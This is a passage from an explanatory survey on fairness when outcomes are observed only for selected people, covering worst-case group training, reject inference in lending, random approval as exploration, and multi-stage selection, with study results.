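The proposed remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average. In the example, the setting would stay at 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.25. Group B would remain at 400 users, while group A would shrink from 600 towards 400. By round 4, protecting group B would leave the service with about 884 users instead of 927.

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on images and text, requires knowing who belongs to each group. Hashimoto and colleagues' version requires only a minimum size for the smallest group. It minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the data could produce, within a limit set by that size. In practice, training minimises the average of (loss − η)² across everyone, counting anyone whose loss is below a threshold η as zero. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is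 at least as high as the average loss of any group above the minimum size, so keeping it low keeps the average loss low for every such group. In the simulation, this kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested the method on an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American or Standard American English. They built ten versions, one with ERM and one with worst-case training for each of five mixtures of the dialects. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues then used these answers to simulate repeated retraining. For African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly lower figures for Standard American English.

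The workers were assigned a dialect rather than chosen because they used it, and they only said whether they would keep using the system. The experiment supports the idea that users respond to errors, but the long-run decline was only simulated. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that worst-case training may focus on outliers or on data planted by an attacker, and they consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions.

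### Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap in their records with reject inference, in which they estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved and add them to the training data. This can be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a model trained on approved Malaysian businesses that rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and none as low risk. The paper treats this as evidence that the rejections were well founded, but nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid.

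A proper test requires outcomes for people the lender would normally reject. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had these outcomes for *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained models on the normally accepted borrowers and tested them on the randomly accepted ones. The last column of the table shows the bad-loan rate when a lender accepts only the safest applicants, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

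| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejected applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman's method, adapted | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues developed the last method themselves. It sets aside the rejected applicants who are most and least like accepted ones, labels only those about whom a simple model is confident, and stops when more labels no longer help. It reduced bad loans by less than two percentage points, and they conclude that reject inference has only modest potential. Reweighting, which can't make up for kinds of people Monedo never accepted, helped even less.

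Bias in testing was a larger problem than bias in training. When the researchers tested a model only on accepted borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was typically wrong by 0.123, and reweighting did not help. They reduced the error to 0.011 by including rejected applicants in the test. They drew each rejected applicant's outcome at random, using the risk that an existing model assigned, and averaged over many draws. They estimate that better testing could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents from better training.

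Reject inference may also do harm when a lender repeats it. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses over a cycle of retraining.

### Accepting some people at random

A lender can observe outcomes instead of guessing them if it randomly approves some applicants below its cut-off. If it approves 5% of them, each approved applicant counts 20 times in the training data. The lender sets the rate, so it doesn't have to estimate the weight, and a loan officer's unrecorded impressions can't affect which of these applicants are approved. CUNY's open admissions could similarly provide outcomes for students whom a selective policy would have rejected.

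The main cost of approving loans at random is more bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed on each bad loan. Under these assumptions, Monedo's random approvals would have cost about $59 more per loan than its usual ones, or about $117,000 in total.

A lender can reduce the cost by exploring selectively. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes accepting some applicants of types whose outcomes are poorly known, and lets the lender favour those who seem most likely to repay. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests a small loan or an internship as a cheaper trial. But someone who repays a small loan might not repay a large one, and the paper shows that full acceptance brings the next cut-off closer to the best one than a trial does.

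*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows why some exploration is necessary. Among the people a lender has accepted, the true positive rate is always 100%, because all of them were accepted. An equal opportunity check limited to those people will never show a gap between groups, no matter how many reliable applicants the lender rejected. Predicting the missing outcomes helps only if the predictions are good. If the lender rejects 60% of a group and underestimates the repayment rate of those rejected applicants by 10 percentage points, its estimate for the whole group will be 6 points too low.

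The SELLF method discourages a lender from making accepted and rejected applicants too different, so the lender approves some uncertain cases. In a simulation where applicants' credit scores rose after repayment and fell after default, four methods that relied on accepted applicants' outcomes left gaps in true positive rates of 30 to 41 percentage points, while SELLF left a gap of 3. Each simulated lender started with 1,000 units of money. The lender that only maximised profit ended with about 1,625, while the one using SELLF ended with about 1,246, or about 60% less profit. A version of SELLF that never accepted the least promising applicants had a gap of 5 points and ended with 1,326.

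There are also ethical objections. A borrower who cannot repay may be left with debts and a damaged credit record. Smaller loans limit this harm but do not remove it. A lottery also treats similar applicants differently by chance. One reply is that a fixed cut-off may already exclude reliable people without evidence, and the lottery gives them a chance to show they can repay. That reply is much weaker for police searches, where being selected is a burden, and for bail, where a mistake can harm someone else. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that trying out a policy to learn from it may be infeasible when the stakes are high, and suggest adapting their method to historical data.

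In such cases, researchers can sometimes use existing variation in decisions. If one judge releases defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained, their outcomes help show what might have happened if the stricter judge had released similar defendants. This works best if courts assign cases roughly at random. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgements of how patients would have recovered if treatment decisions had not hidden the outcome. It treats these judgements as imperfect and keeps them separate from observed outcomes. *Hiring as Exploration*, a 2024 paper on screening job applicants, was limited to a firm's past records, which contain no interview results for people the firm did not interview.

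### Selection in several rounds

Employers often choose people in stages. For example, an agency might screen applications before the employer interviews a shortlist, so the employer knows the outcomes only of people who pass both stages. The best plan for the whole selection process depends on how all the features are distributed among all the applicants, which the employer cannot learn from these records.

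Goel and colleagues designed a method that does not need this information. At each stage, it selects a fixed share of people, choosing those with the highest estimated chance of success given the features collected so far, subject to demographic parity or equal opportunity. Each organisation can run its own stage without sharing data. The method assumes that people who look better at the second stage are no less likely to have passed the first. If so, the probability that its choices differ from the best plan's is at most the chance that someone exactly at the final cut-off would have failed the first stage. Differences are therefore rare if the first stage is lenient and the two stages tend to agree.

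On the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data, when 30% of people were ultimately selected, the method was as precise as one given the full distribution of features. It still assumes that past decisions used only recorded features.
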